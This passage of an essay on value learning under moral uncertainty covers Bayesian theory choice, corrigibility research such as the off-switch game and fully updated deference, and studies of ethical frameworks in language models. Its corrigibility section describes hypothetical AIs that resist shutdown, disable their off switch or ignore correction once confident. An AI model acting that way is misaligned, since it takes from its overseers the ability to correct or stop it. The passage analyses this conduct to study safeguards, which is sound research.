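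*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a check for more complicated models. It compares the ordinary Bayesian result with one chosen to predict well. In a test on estimating the speed of seismic waves, the two results were almost identical when the model was right and clearly different when the model had the wrong sensor positions. The check only doubled the amount of computation.

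For a machine with one user, testing on fresh answers seems the best of these remedies, because it needs no likelihood for "none of these" and takes little effort. But it can detect only failures that the questions bring out. If none of the machine's cases mentions consent, aggregation may pass every test and then fail the first time consent matters. A failed test also doesn't show whether the theory, the error rate or the description of the cases is wrong.

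### Adding new theories

If a test fails, the machine needs a better list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes FERRET, which lets a person teach a robot a feature it lacks. The person can move the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, or rearrange objects to show the same change. This suits physical preferences, such as keeping cups away from laptops, but a person cannot demonstrate a concept like consent by moving a robot's arm.

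*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses in words. Its system, GOOD, helps people with tasks such as shopping for a cake. After each exchange, the language model suggests new sets of goals, such as "no dairy", and removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and GOOD keeps those that win most often. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, GOOD followed what users wanted better than systems without explicit goals. Ma and colleagues do not claim that its beliefs are optimal or converge on the truth, and the goals it infers are requests rather than moral principles.

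A theory invented to explain a set of answers is bound to fit them, whether or not it is right. Suppose a person's ten answers contradict aggregation three times, and a language model proposes a theory that matches all ten. With a 10% error rate, the new theory makes the answers 9³ = 729 times as probable as aggregation does. But ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and the language model could have invented a theory for any of them. If the learner allows for this by giving the new theory 1/1,024 of aggregation's starting credence, the odds slightly favour aggregation.

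The learner can therefore use old answers to suggest a theory but needs new ones to test it. In the consent example, the learner could show the person two cases that aggregation treats alike but she judges differently, and ask her why. If she replies that one of the people had agreed to take the risk, the learner can add a theory that includes consent. It can then write new cases that vary consent separately from age and the number of lives, and check whether the new theory predicts her answers.

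## When to commit to one theory

A learner commits to one theory when it drops all the others from later inference and action. A learner that merely acts on the most probable theory can still switch if the answers it gets change. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, describe following one theory as giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. They also argue that a decision-maker should update such weights by Bayes' rule as moral evidence comes in, but a committed learner's weights stay the same whatever the evidence.

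Commitment makes a learner simpler and easier to predict. In the running example, a learner with credence 0.80 in the threshold theory has a 29% chance of switching its leading theory if it repeats the question at n = 3, and a user could reasonably find that unsettling. Commitment also saves computation. The saving is trivial with two theories, but exact Bayesian updating over many connected variables is at least as hard as finding the shortest route through a large set of cities. However, a learner that commits to the wrong theory cannot correct itself.

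### The value of one more question

For the person who said "yes" at 100, "yes" at 20 and "no" at 3, a machine that commits to a theory now will choose the threshold theory, with a 19.9% chance of being wrong. It could instead ask again at n = 3 before committing.

| Second answer at n = 3 | Probability | Theory the machine then chooses | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 71% | Threshold | 2.8% |
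| "Yes" | 29% | Aggregation | 38.5% |

Asking the question lowers the average chance of error by 6.7 percentage points, to 13.2%. The machine should ask if the loss from asking is less than 6.7% of the loss from using the wrong theory. If the wrong theory would waste an hour of her time, asking is worthwhile if it takes up to four minutes.

This assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad and that her errors are independent. If there is a 50% chance that she simply repeats her earlier "no", the question is worth half as much, about 3.4% of the loss.

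Even an informative question doesn't help the learner choose a theory if no answer would change the choice. Asking at n = 7 would provide 0.09 bits of information about which theory she holds, but the threshold theory would stay ahead after either answer.

A learner can also stop too early because the next question looks worthless on its own. If she says "no" a second time at n = 3, the threshold theory would still be ahead after one more "yes", but not after two. Asking again, and then once more if she says "yes", cuts the risk of choosing the wrong theory from 2.8% to 2.0%. A learner that looks only one question ahead would miss this reduction.

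*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives a stopping rule for robots that learn preferences. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's expected information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every question. If the penalty were small, this rule would not stop at the second "no", because the next question would still bring 0.07 bits. But the rule has no term for the stakes, so a designer who weighs information against the penalty in the same way for every topic would have the robot ask as many questions about coffee as about killing.

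### What moral information is worth

Philosophers use the same calculation for a person's own moral doubts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. Spending it on malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on campaigns against cages for hens would do as much good as 3.8 million such years if hens' conditions matter enough, but she has only 1% credence that they do and 99% that they don't matter at all. She therefore favours the nets. The value of studying the question first depends on how often she thinks the weight of philosophical argument favours the right answer.

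| Reliability of the arguments | Most she should pay to study them |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70% reliability, even a verdict in favour of the hens would raise her credence only to 2.3%, so she would still choose the nets. But two independent investigations, each 70% reliable, would be worth about $0.9 million together, because she would switch if both favoured the hens. In practice, philosophical arguments are seldom independent, because people who write about the same question read one another's work.

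MacAskill and his co-authors suggest using how often past study has changed someone's mind to estimate the chance that it will change again. A learner could likewise count how often recent answers changed its leading theory, but the count would mean little if no answer to the questions it asked could have changed that theory.

### When the machine cannot undo its choice

The two mistakes are not equally bad if one is a wrongful killing. Suppose the machine can cause one death to save three people, and the person would mind a wrongful killing ten times as much as a wrongful failure to act. The machine should then act only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that she would permit it.

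Both the aggregation theory and the threshold theory with k at 2 permit the act, and their combined credence is 0.24. One more "yes" at n = 3 would raise it to 0.74, and a second to 0.96. The machine should therefore ask again and act only after two more yeses. A machine that followed whichever theory had the highest credence would kill someone after the first "yes", when aggregation reaches 0.62.

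This reasoning applies only if the machine can wait. If the three people will die before she answers twice, doing nothing is also irreversible, and the machine has to decide using the evidence it already has.

### How a commitment protects itself

Once a learner has dropped a theory, it has no reason to ask questions that could bring the theory back. If it has a credence of 1 in one theory, every question has zero expected information gain about which theory is right.

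A learner that has committed to one theory may also misread contrary answers that the person volunteers. Suppose it has committed to the aggregation theory but still estimates how often the person makes mistakes. She says "no" five times at n = 5 and "yes" five times at n = 50. The learner estimates that she errs half the time, as if she were answering at random, and gives her later answers no weight. The threshold theory with k at 10 and a 10% error rate makes those ten answers about 360 times as probable as aggregation does at its best-fitting error rate, but the committed learner never compares the two theories.

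If the learner commits to a flexible theory, it may also fail to notice that the theory is wrong. Suppose it has committed to the threshold theory and the person it is learning from says "yes" to everything. The learner lowers the threshold k to 2, and the theory then gives the same verdicts as aggregation until a case involves something other than deaths.

Evidence can reverse a very small credence but not a credence of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior credence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Suppose a learner choosing between aggregation and absolutism has a one-in-a-million credence in aggregation. Seven yes answers in a row, each multiplying the odds of aggregation by nine, would raise that credence to 0.83.

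### People who change their minds

Early answers are a poor basis for committing to one theory. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological research in which people facing an unfamiliar kind of decision form their preferences as they go, so their first few choices may not reflect what they eventually prefer.

A person's answers can also change over time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that researchers usually ask each participant a set of moral questions only once, which is reasonable only if the answers would be the same later. Answers may differ because the person has changed her view, or because of a passing mood or something in her surroundings that nobody recorded.

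The order of the answers helps distinguish a change of view from noise. Three yeses followed by three noes at n = 3 suggest that she changed her mind, while the same six answers in alternation suggest that she is guessing or torn. The learner in the running example treats the two sequences identically because it multiplies the same six numbers either way. To tell them apart, it needs to keep the order of her answers and include the hypothesis that she changed her mind.

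Without that hypothesis, a long history becomes a burden. If someone says "yes" 50 times and then becomes an absolutist, a learner that started at even odds between aggregation and absolutism needs 50 noes just to return to even odds. A designer can fix this by assuming a small chance h that she switches theories between one answer and the next:

credence before the next answer = (1 − h) × credence now + h × (1 − credence now)

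With h at 1%, the credence in each theory is at least 0.01 whenever a new answer arrives, and three noes are enough to raise the credence in absolutism to about 0.90.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's decisions change through different mechanisms, and that some participants came to consider fewer factors over time. Such a person may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of the questions. Before deciding whether to follow the change, a machine could describe it to her and ask whether she stands by it.

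### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

A person can also correct a machine by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

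The advantage shrinks as the robot learns. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) develops an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant treats every value of the booking within a certain range as equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. The last column gives the share of misleading answers above which the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth calculated the 1.2% figure, and the other two come from the same method.

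| What the hotel may be worth to Alice | Book at once | Propose and wait | Misleading answers it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | None |

If Alice's answers were wrong 10% of the time, like those in the running example, only the first assistant would wait for her approval. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

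gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here U is the action's value to her, π′(U) is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² approaches zero and only the loss remains.

Neth points out that an assistant that meets the standard assumptions of decision theory always has reason to hear Alice's answer if hearing it takes no time or resources, but may then ignore it instead of deferring to her. This matters more when the assistant is confident and is considering an action with permanent effects. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange forever.

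In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that takes orders from an imperfect person. As the robot learned her preferences, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. This is desirable if its model of her is right. But a robot whose model lacked features she cared about obeyed less than it should have, although it needed her corrections more. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots a richer model than they seem to need.

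### Fully updated deference

In these models the machine accepts correction because the person has information that it lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this makes uncertainty an unreliable safeguard, since the machine could extract that information and then stop deferring. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose a machine is unsure which of two normative theories its user holds. It estimates that acting now would achieve 50% of what she wants, and that she would achieve 80% by herself if it let her switch it off. If those are its only options, it should let her. But it could also resist, question her until it was 95% sure of her theory, and then act, which it expects to achieve 95%. It can predict this from the start, so it may resist while it is still very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge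 a version of this problem, in which a robot that has other ways to learn might disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell argued that a machine becomes certain of terrible values only if its prior assigned zero probability to the true ones. A machine with a sound prior observes more, asks permission and acts cautiously while it is in doubt. He also argued that even if the prior excluded people's exact values, a machine that gave them 99.9% of what they wanted would probably still do much better than they could unaided.

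Yudkowsky argued that a machine doesn't have to be certain before it stops investigating. It stops when the expected benefit of more information no longer justifies the time and resources needed to get it, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same mathematical point when they note that a machine that can learn nothing more behaves exactly as if it had one fixed goal. Yudkowsky expects the average to be disastrously wrong under any prior that people currently know how to write down.

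Russell's reply successfully defends uncertainty itself. If the user's theory is on the list and the machine interprets her answers correctly, the 95% is accurate, and resisting the switch would serve her values better, leaving aside any wish to remain in control. The failure comes from a bad prior or a bad choice rule. But Yudkowsky is right that people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got these things wrong, and uncertainty within a faulty model does not protect against its faults.

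For a learner with a short list of theories, Yudkowsky's objection is the more serious. If the person cares about consent and no listed theory mentions it, the machine's 95% confidence is unfounded and will lead it to resist correction. Russell's 99.9% offers little reassurance either. A rule that permits killing only to save at least a million lives and a rule that never permits it agree in almost every case anyone will face, but in the rest the first permits a killing that the second forbids.

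Even a good prior has to work in a changing world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for making machines uncertain, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how they should keep updating when the possible states of the world may need redefining. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a machine and a person each see only part of the situation, the machine can have reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational.

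### Safeguards against locking in a mistake

The simplest safeguard is a credence floor, which keeps every theory on the list at or above, say, 1%, but doesn't protect theories left off the list. It has much the same effect as assuming a 1% chance that the person changes her mind. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra doubt makes it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it has many options. The floor also makes fanaticism worse, since a theory with extreme scores keeps at least 1% of the weight however strong the evidence against it. A designer can avoid worsening fanaticism by applying the floor when the machine updates its credences but not when it acts.

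A second safeguard is to require more confidence when more is at stake, as in the example where the machine needed to be 91% sure. If a wrongful act is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful omission, the threshold rises to 99.9%. This works well if the learner's credences are accurate, but it gives little protection against overconfidence when all of the learner's theories are wrong. If the learner considers only aggregation and absolutism, raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% increases the required lead by just one answer.

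A scheduled review takes place whether or not the machine has doubts. Suppose that every month a machine that follows aggregation asks someone three differently worded questions at n = 3, and reopens its list if at least two answers are "no". Someone who still holds aggregation would trigger this by mistake in 2.8% of reviews, or about once in three years. Someone who had become an absolutist would trigger it in 97.2% of reviews. People can also review a machine's principles, as well as its estimates. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company says it intends to revise the document as understanding improves. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes this passage and asks for a firmer commitment, at least to consult the latest Claude Opus model about changes and to disclose when Anthropic overrode the model's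 objections.

The last safeguard is to require the machine to accept correction, however confident it is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows why a designer might want this. In his model, programmers have a 10% chance of reversing a sign in a robot's reward function. One action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, but a robot with the reversed sign values the bad case at +54 and ignores an order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points, more than the robot could gain at its best. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 points. Carey argues that it is safer to rely on one small, verified component than on an entire prior being free of errors.

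Hard-coding shutdown fails if the robot can avoid situations where someone could press the button. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the button left it worse off.

Later proposals try to close this gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals strictly above the machine's task, so no success at the task can outweigh them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach satisfies formal criteria for accepting correction without requiring the machine to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method for making a machine with any goal accept changes to that goal, even if the machine isn't trying to satisfy human preferences.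 Anthropic asks for a similar disposition in words: it wants Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

The duty to defer has its own dangers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares deference to respecting a patient's decision even when one is sure it is wrong, but warns that many people could suffer or die if a system running a city's electricity grid shut down on one person's order. Designers therefore have to decide who may correct a machine and whether some orders need a second person's agreement. The duty also has no effect until somebody objects, so a machine could obey every order to stop and still follow the wrong theory for years because nobody had noticed. A monthly review would make this much less likely.

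## Ethical frameworks in language models

Developers train large language models on text that includes a good deal of moral philosophy, so a designer might hope that a model already contains the rival theories a learner must choose among. A model can often work out what a named theory recommends, but the evidence that any such theory produces the model's own moral judgments is much weaker.

### Following a theory on request

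*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, includes 150 cases covering five theories: Kant's theory of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. Gauthier held that moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. For each case, experts in moral philosophy listed the points that good reasoning under the relevant theory should make and weighted them by importance. A language model then judged which of these points the tested models had made.

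The researchers told the models which theory to use. On average, the models scored 65.9% for Kant's theory, 64.8% for Bentham's, 58.0% for Aristotle's and 56.7% for Gauthier's. These scores are weighted shares of the experts' points, not how often a model reached the theory's verdict. Each theory had its own lists of points, so the averages can't show that Aristotle's virtue ethics is harder to apply than Bentham's utilitarianism. Scores varied much more between models than between theories, ranging from 27.9% to 74.7% on virtue ethics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether such tests are sensitive enough to detect the abilities that models already have. It checks whether lists that newer models wrote for 100 MoReBench cases cover the experts' points.

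A value learner could use a language model, instead of handwritten formulas, to predict how a follower of each theory would answer. It would have to allow for how well the model applies each theory. For example, a person might follow virtue ethics exactly, while the model correctly predicts what virtue ethics recommends in only 70% of cases. If the model's utilitarian predictions match her answers in 75% of cases, a learner that assumes the same error rate for both theories will come to favour utilitarianism.

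### Looking for theories inside a model

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for ethical theories in the activations (internal numerical values) of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of a question from a model's activations. They trained a separate probe on each of five sets of questions from the ETHICS benchmark, covering deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. If a model placed everything on a single scale from bad to good, a probe trained on one set should work about equally well on the others.

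In Llama 3.3 70B, probes tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on reached about 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. They transferred unevenly to other kinds of questions. A deontology probe scored 67% on virtue questions, but a commonsense probe scored 51% on justice questions, which is about chance. The probes also stayed highly confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that models represent the frameworks separately, though with a lot of overlap.

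Differences between the questions may explain much of this result. The utilitarian questions ask which of two situations is preferable, while the virtue questions ask whether a behaviour reflects a particular trait. Someone can answer the virtue questions correctly without deciding whether anything is right or wrong. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because the task has changed, even if the model uses a single scale for all moral judgments.

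Later checks by the same researchers support this caution. When they reworded questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so their predictions depended partly on the benchmark's wording. The researchers also pushed the model's activations in the directions the probes had found. This changed how often the model picked option A over option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate.

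The study also tested whether a model's answers become less stable when two probes disagree. It measured disagreement with a conflict score,

C = |p<sub>d</sub> − p<sub>u</sub>| × min(c<sub>d</sub>, c<sub>u</sub>)

where p<sub>d</sub> and p<sub>u</sub> are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes assign to a positive answer, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, each has a confidence of 0.8 and the conflict is 0.64. If they give 0.9 and 0.45, the second probe is barely confident and the conflict is only 0.045. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and found that answers varied more when conflict was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. But difficult questions could cause both the conflict and the variation, and the study did not control for difficulty.

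Even a good measure of how much a model's answers vary would not show that the model is undecided between moral theories. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% might contain two theories with firm and opposite answers, or one theory on which the options are nearly tied. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti et al., 2025) measured how confidently 32 open models chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma, such as those about age and those about numbers. Randomly dropping a tenth of the models' attention weights made them less confident and brought 24 of the 32 closer to average human preferences. This noise reduced overconfidence, but it carried no information about which theory anyone holds.

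### The labels that models give their answers

A simpler approach is to ask a model which theory it used. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered with extended reasoning on, and again with it off or at its minimum. It also chose one of six labels for each verdict: utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other.

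At least 75% of the labels were utilitarian or deontological. Gemini used the utilitarian label most, for about 59% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 leaned towards deontology. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48%, GPT-5.5 used both labels more often, and the other three models hardly changed. No single model's shift was statistically significant.

Reasoning changed the label in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1% to 9%. Some of these changes are probably noise, because when Madur put each scenario to the same model three times without changing the setting, the label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict in 0 to 7.

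Two of the trolley problems show why a label is weak evidence of the theory behind a verdict. All five models approved of pulling a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one, and labelled that answer utilitarian. Four of them then rejected pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, and labelled that answer deontological. A utilitarian who counted only lives would treat the two cases alike, so either these four models switch theories between cases or something other than utilitarianism produced the first verdict. A single rule against using people as a means could explain both answers. GPT-5.5 labelled its lever verdict utilitarian, but its explanation includes the point that the worker on the side track is not used as a means in the same direct way.

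The answer format may have encouraged this, because the models had to write the verdict before the label. If a model picks whichever label suits its verdict, the label is equally probable under every theory that could have produced that verdict. The label then has a Bayes factor of 1, so a learner should ignore it.

Madur also compared the labels with the philosophical vocabulary in the models' reasoning. They matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is based on only 25 pieces of reasoning, since the other 261 contained none of the chosen words. A match is not strong evidence either, because a model can use a theory's vocabulary to defend an answer it reached another way. Madur advises checking the labels against the content of the reasoning before relying on them.

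Step-by-step analysis of models' reasoning does not reveal a single theory either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps. Another language model then divided 100 points among MoReBench's five theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves between steps, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same leader throughout. If the leader at each step were picked at random from three equally likely theories, it would change in 67% of moves and stay the same in 11% of answers, so the models were only a little steadier than that. The method may exaggerate the switching, because the leader typically got only about 35 points, so a small change of emphasis could replace it, and because the instructions for the third step asked for multiple perspectives.

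### Consistency within one theory

A model that follows an ethical theory should at least apply it consistently. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this on three fairly small open models with four scenarios. In one, a woman dying with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts reflecting each theory without naming it. They used a language model to help translate the answers into logical statements, then checked each pair of answers for contradictions.

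| Theory suggested by the prompts | Contradictory pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 |

These totals add up the results for each scenario. The study's headline figure of 78% covers only the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

Even these figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One deontological prompt presents the lie as breaking a universal duty to tell the truth. Another presents telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question of whether this is morally correct, but they are about opposite acts. In the researchers' worked example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a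 conflict, but a person could easily believe both.

Madur's larger models were much more stable when only the wording changed. Each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten dilemmas. A model that follows a theory needs this stability, but a model could also get it by memorizing standard answers to well-known dilemmas.

### Training a model towards one theory

A developer can try to train a theory into a model rather than look for one already there. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, towards utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They took 680 two-option dilemmas from an existing dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason under each theory and choose an option. They then trained the copies on dilemmas where the theories disagreed. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's option, lost 1 point for choosing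 the other, and could earn up to 2 more points for using the theory's vocabulary. They kept back 50 dilemmas for testing.

| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The gains of 0.757 and 0.450 are not increases in the share of dilemmas that the model got right. An and Du first calculate a raw score s for each theory, which is the average probability that the model gives to the theory's option. They then apply a softmax across the three theories:

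score for theory f = exp(s<sub>f</sub> ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s<sub>g</sub> ÷ τ)

The three scores therefore add up to 1, and a small τ magnifies the differences between them. With τ at 0.1, a model that matched virtue ethics in 70% of dilemmas and each of the other theories in 60% would score 0.58 for virtue ethics, close to the starting score in the table. An and Du suggest that training for virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned that way, but that lean may have been slight.

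The test was also easier than "unseen scenarios" suggests. The 50 test dilemmas came from the same dataset as the training ones, and the same language model had chosen the correct answers for both. An and Du report each copy's best result on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours chance peaks. The deontology score, for example, peaked halfway through training and then fell. Each dilemma has only two options, so at least two of the three theories always agree, and no single dilemma can distinguish all three.

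The utilitarian result is still large enough to show that a small model can learn to make the choices Claude Sonnet 4 attributes to one theory, in new dilemmas like those it was trained on. But this kind of training commits the model to a theory before it has interacted with its user.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) adjust a model as it generates text instead of retraining it. A user can ask for, say, 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological reasoning. The 70% is a weight in a blend, not the probability that the user is a utilitarian. The researchers tested older models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and measured success by whether the answer named utilitarianism or deontology, and by how probable each name was at a fixed point in the text. The method selects some of the parts of the model to adjust by how closely they are associated with those same words, so it may control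 the label more than the reasoning, although Yuan and colleagues report that a human evaluation also supported the method.

### Recovering principles from preferences

A value learner has to infer a person's principles from her choices. Inverse constitutional AI attempts something similar with pairs of chatbot answers in which someone has marked the better one. A language model proposes plain-language principles that might explain the choices. The method then selects a short list of these, or "constitution", and tests whether a model that follows it makes the same choices.

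Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used three collections of preferences to examine a method that returns a single list of principles and gives no probabilities for rival lists. They found that different ways of proposing principles can produce lists that differ in content but predict choices equally well. A learner should then divide its credence between the lists instead of reporting only one.

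A list of principles doesn't determine a choice when the principles conflict. Suppose the list favours accurate, short and polite answers, and one answer is more accurate while the other is shorter and more polite. A majority vote among the principles picks the shorter, more polite answer, while a rule that puts accuracy first picks the more accurate one. When Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists by majority vote and by asking a language model to judge, the two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. Rewriting the weaker principles raised this to 78%. Different language models agreed on which answer a principle favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task.

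Each hypothesis would therefore have to combine a list of principles with a way of applying them. A learner could calculate a credence for each combination. But even the better methods in this study predicted only about 65% of new choices, so the learner could easily become certain of one combination when all of them were wrong.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved the original method and produced readable lists, but preferences that depend on subtle differences between answers remained a significant challenge. Giving the lists to a model as instructions did not clearly improve its performance. The data also pool many people's choices, often about an answer's general quality, so the lists describe the group's tastes better than one person's ethics.

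### A developer that declines to choose

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to take moral intuitions seriously even when they are hard to justify systematically. This uncertainty is about which position is right, so Claude cannot infer from it which theory a particular user holds.

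Someone's credences are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims they give 70% credence turn out to be true. We can check this for a weather forecaster, or for a machine that predicts what its user will say, but not for ethical theories, because there is no agreed set of right answers to compare them with. In ethics, being calibrated can only mean something looser, such as being no more confident than the arguments justify.

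Anthropic also limits how far this uncertainty can affect what Claude does. It wants Claude to behave conventionally by default, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties, and Claude must follow them however persuasive the argument for an exception. Because they restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop other people, Claude can always obey all of them by refusing, so they cannot conflict in a way that leaves it no permissible option. These absolute limits on Claude's own actions also bring its constitution closer to deontology than to utilitarianism, so the constitution is not neutral between the theories.

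One objection is that this approach is too vague. The constitution does not assign credences to theories or give a formula for combining them when they conflict, so two models could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts. If language models disagree about what a single principle implies in more than a quarter of cases, as the results on recovered principles suggest, they may well disagree at least as often about a general instruction to balance ethical views. Outsiders would also find it hard to show that Claude had broken such an instruction.

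A model with a fixed ethical theory would repeat that theory's mistakes in every conversation where they mattered and apply the theory to many users who reject it. Anthropic also argues that training on narrow rules can have unintended effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping.

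An experiment by Huang and colleagues offers some support for leaving the choice of theory open. When six OpenAI models reasoned in set steps about 100 scenarios, restricting them to one theory at a time lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. When they answered freely, the restriction made almost no difference. Accuracy here meant agreement with the benchmarks' labels, and the 53.4% is an average over all five theories, so faithfully applying a theory that often disagrees with the labels would lower it.

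A developer could answer much of the objection about vagueness without adopting an ethical theory. It could publish cases where the main theories conflict, the answers it wants in each case, and how often its model gives them. Outsiders could then judge the policy by these answers, which are easier to check than the model's credences or how it labels its own reasoning.
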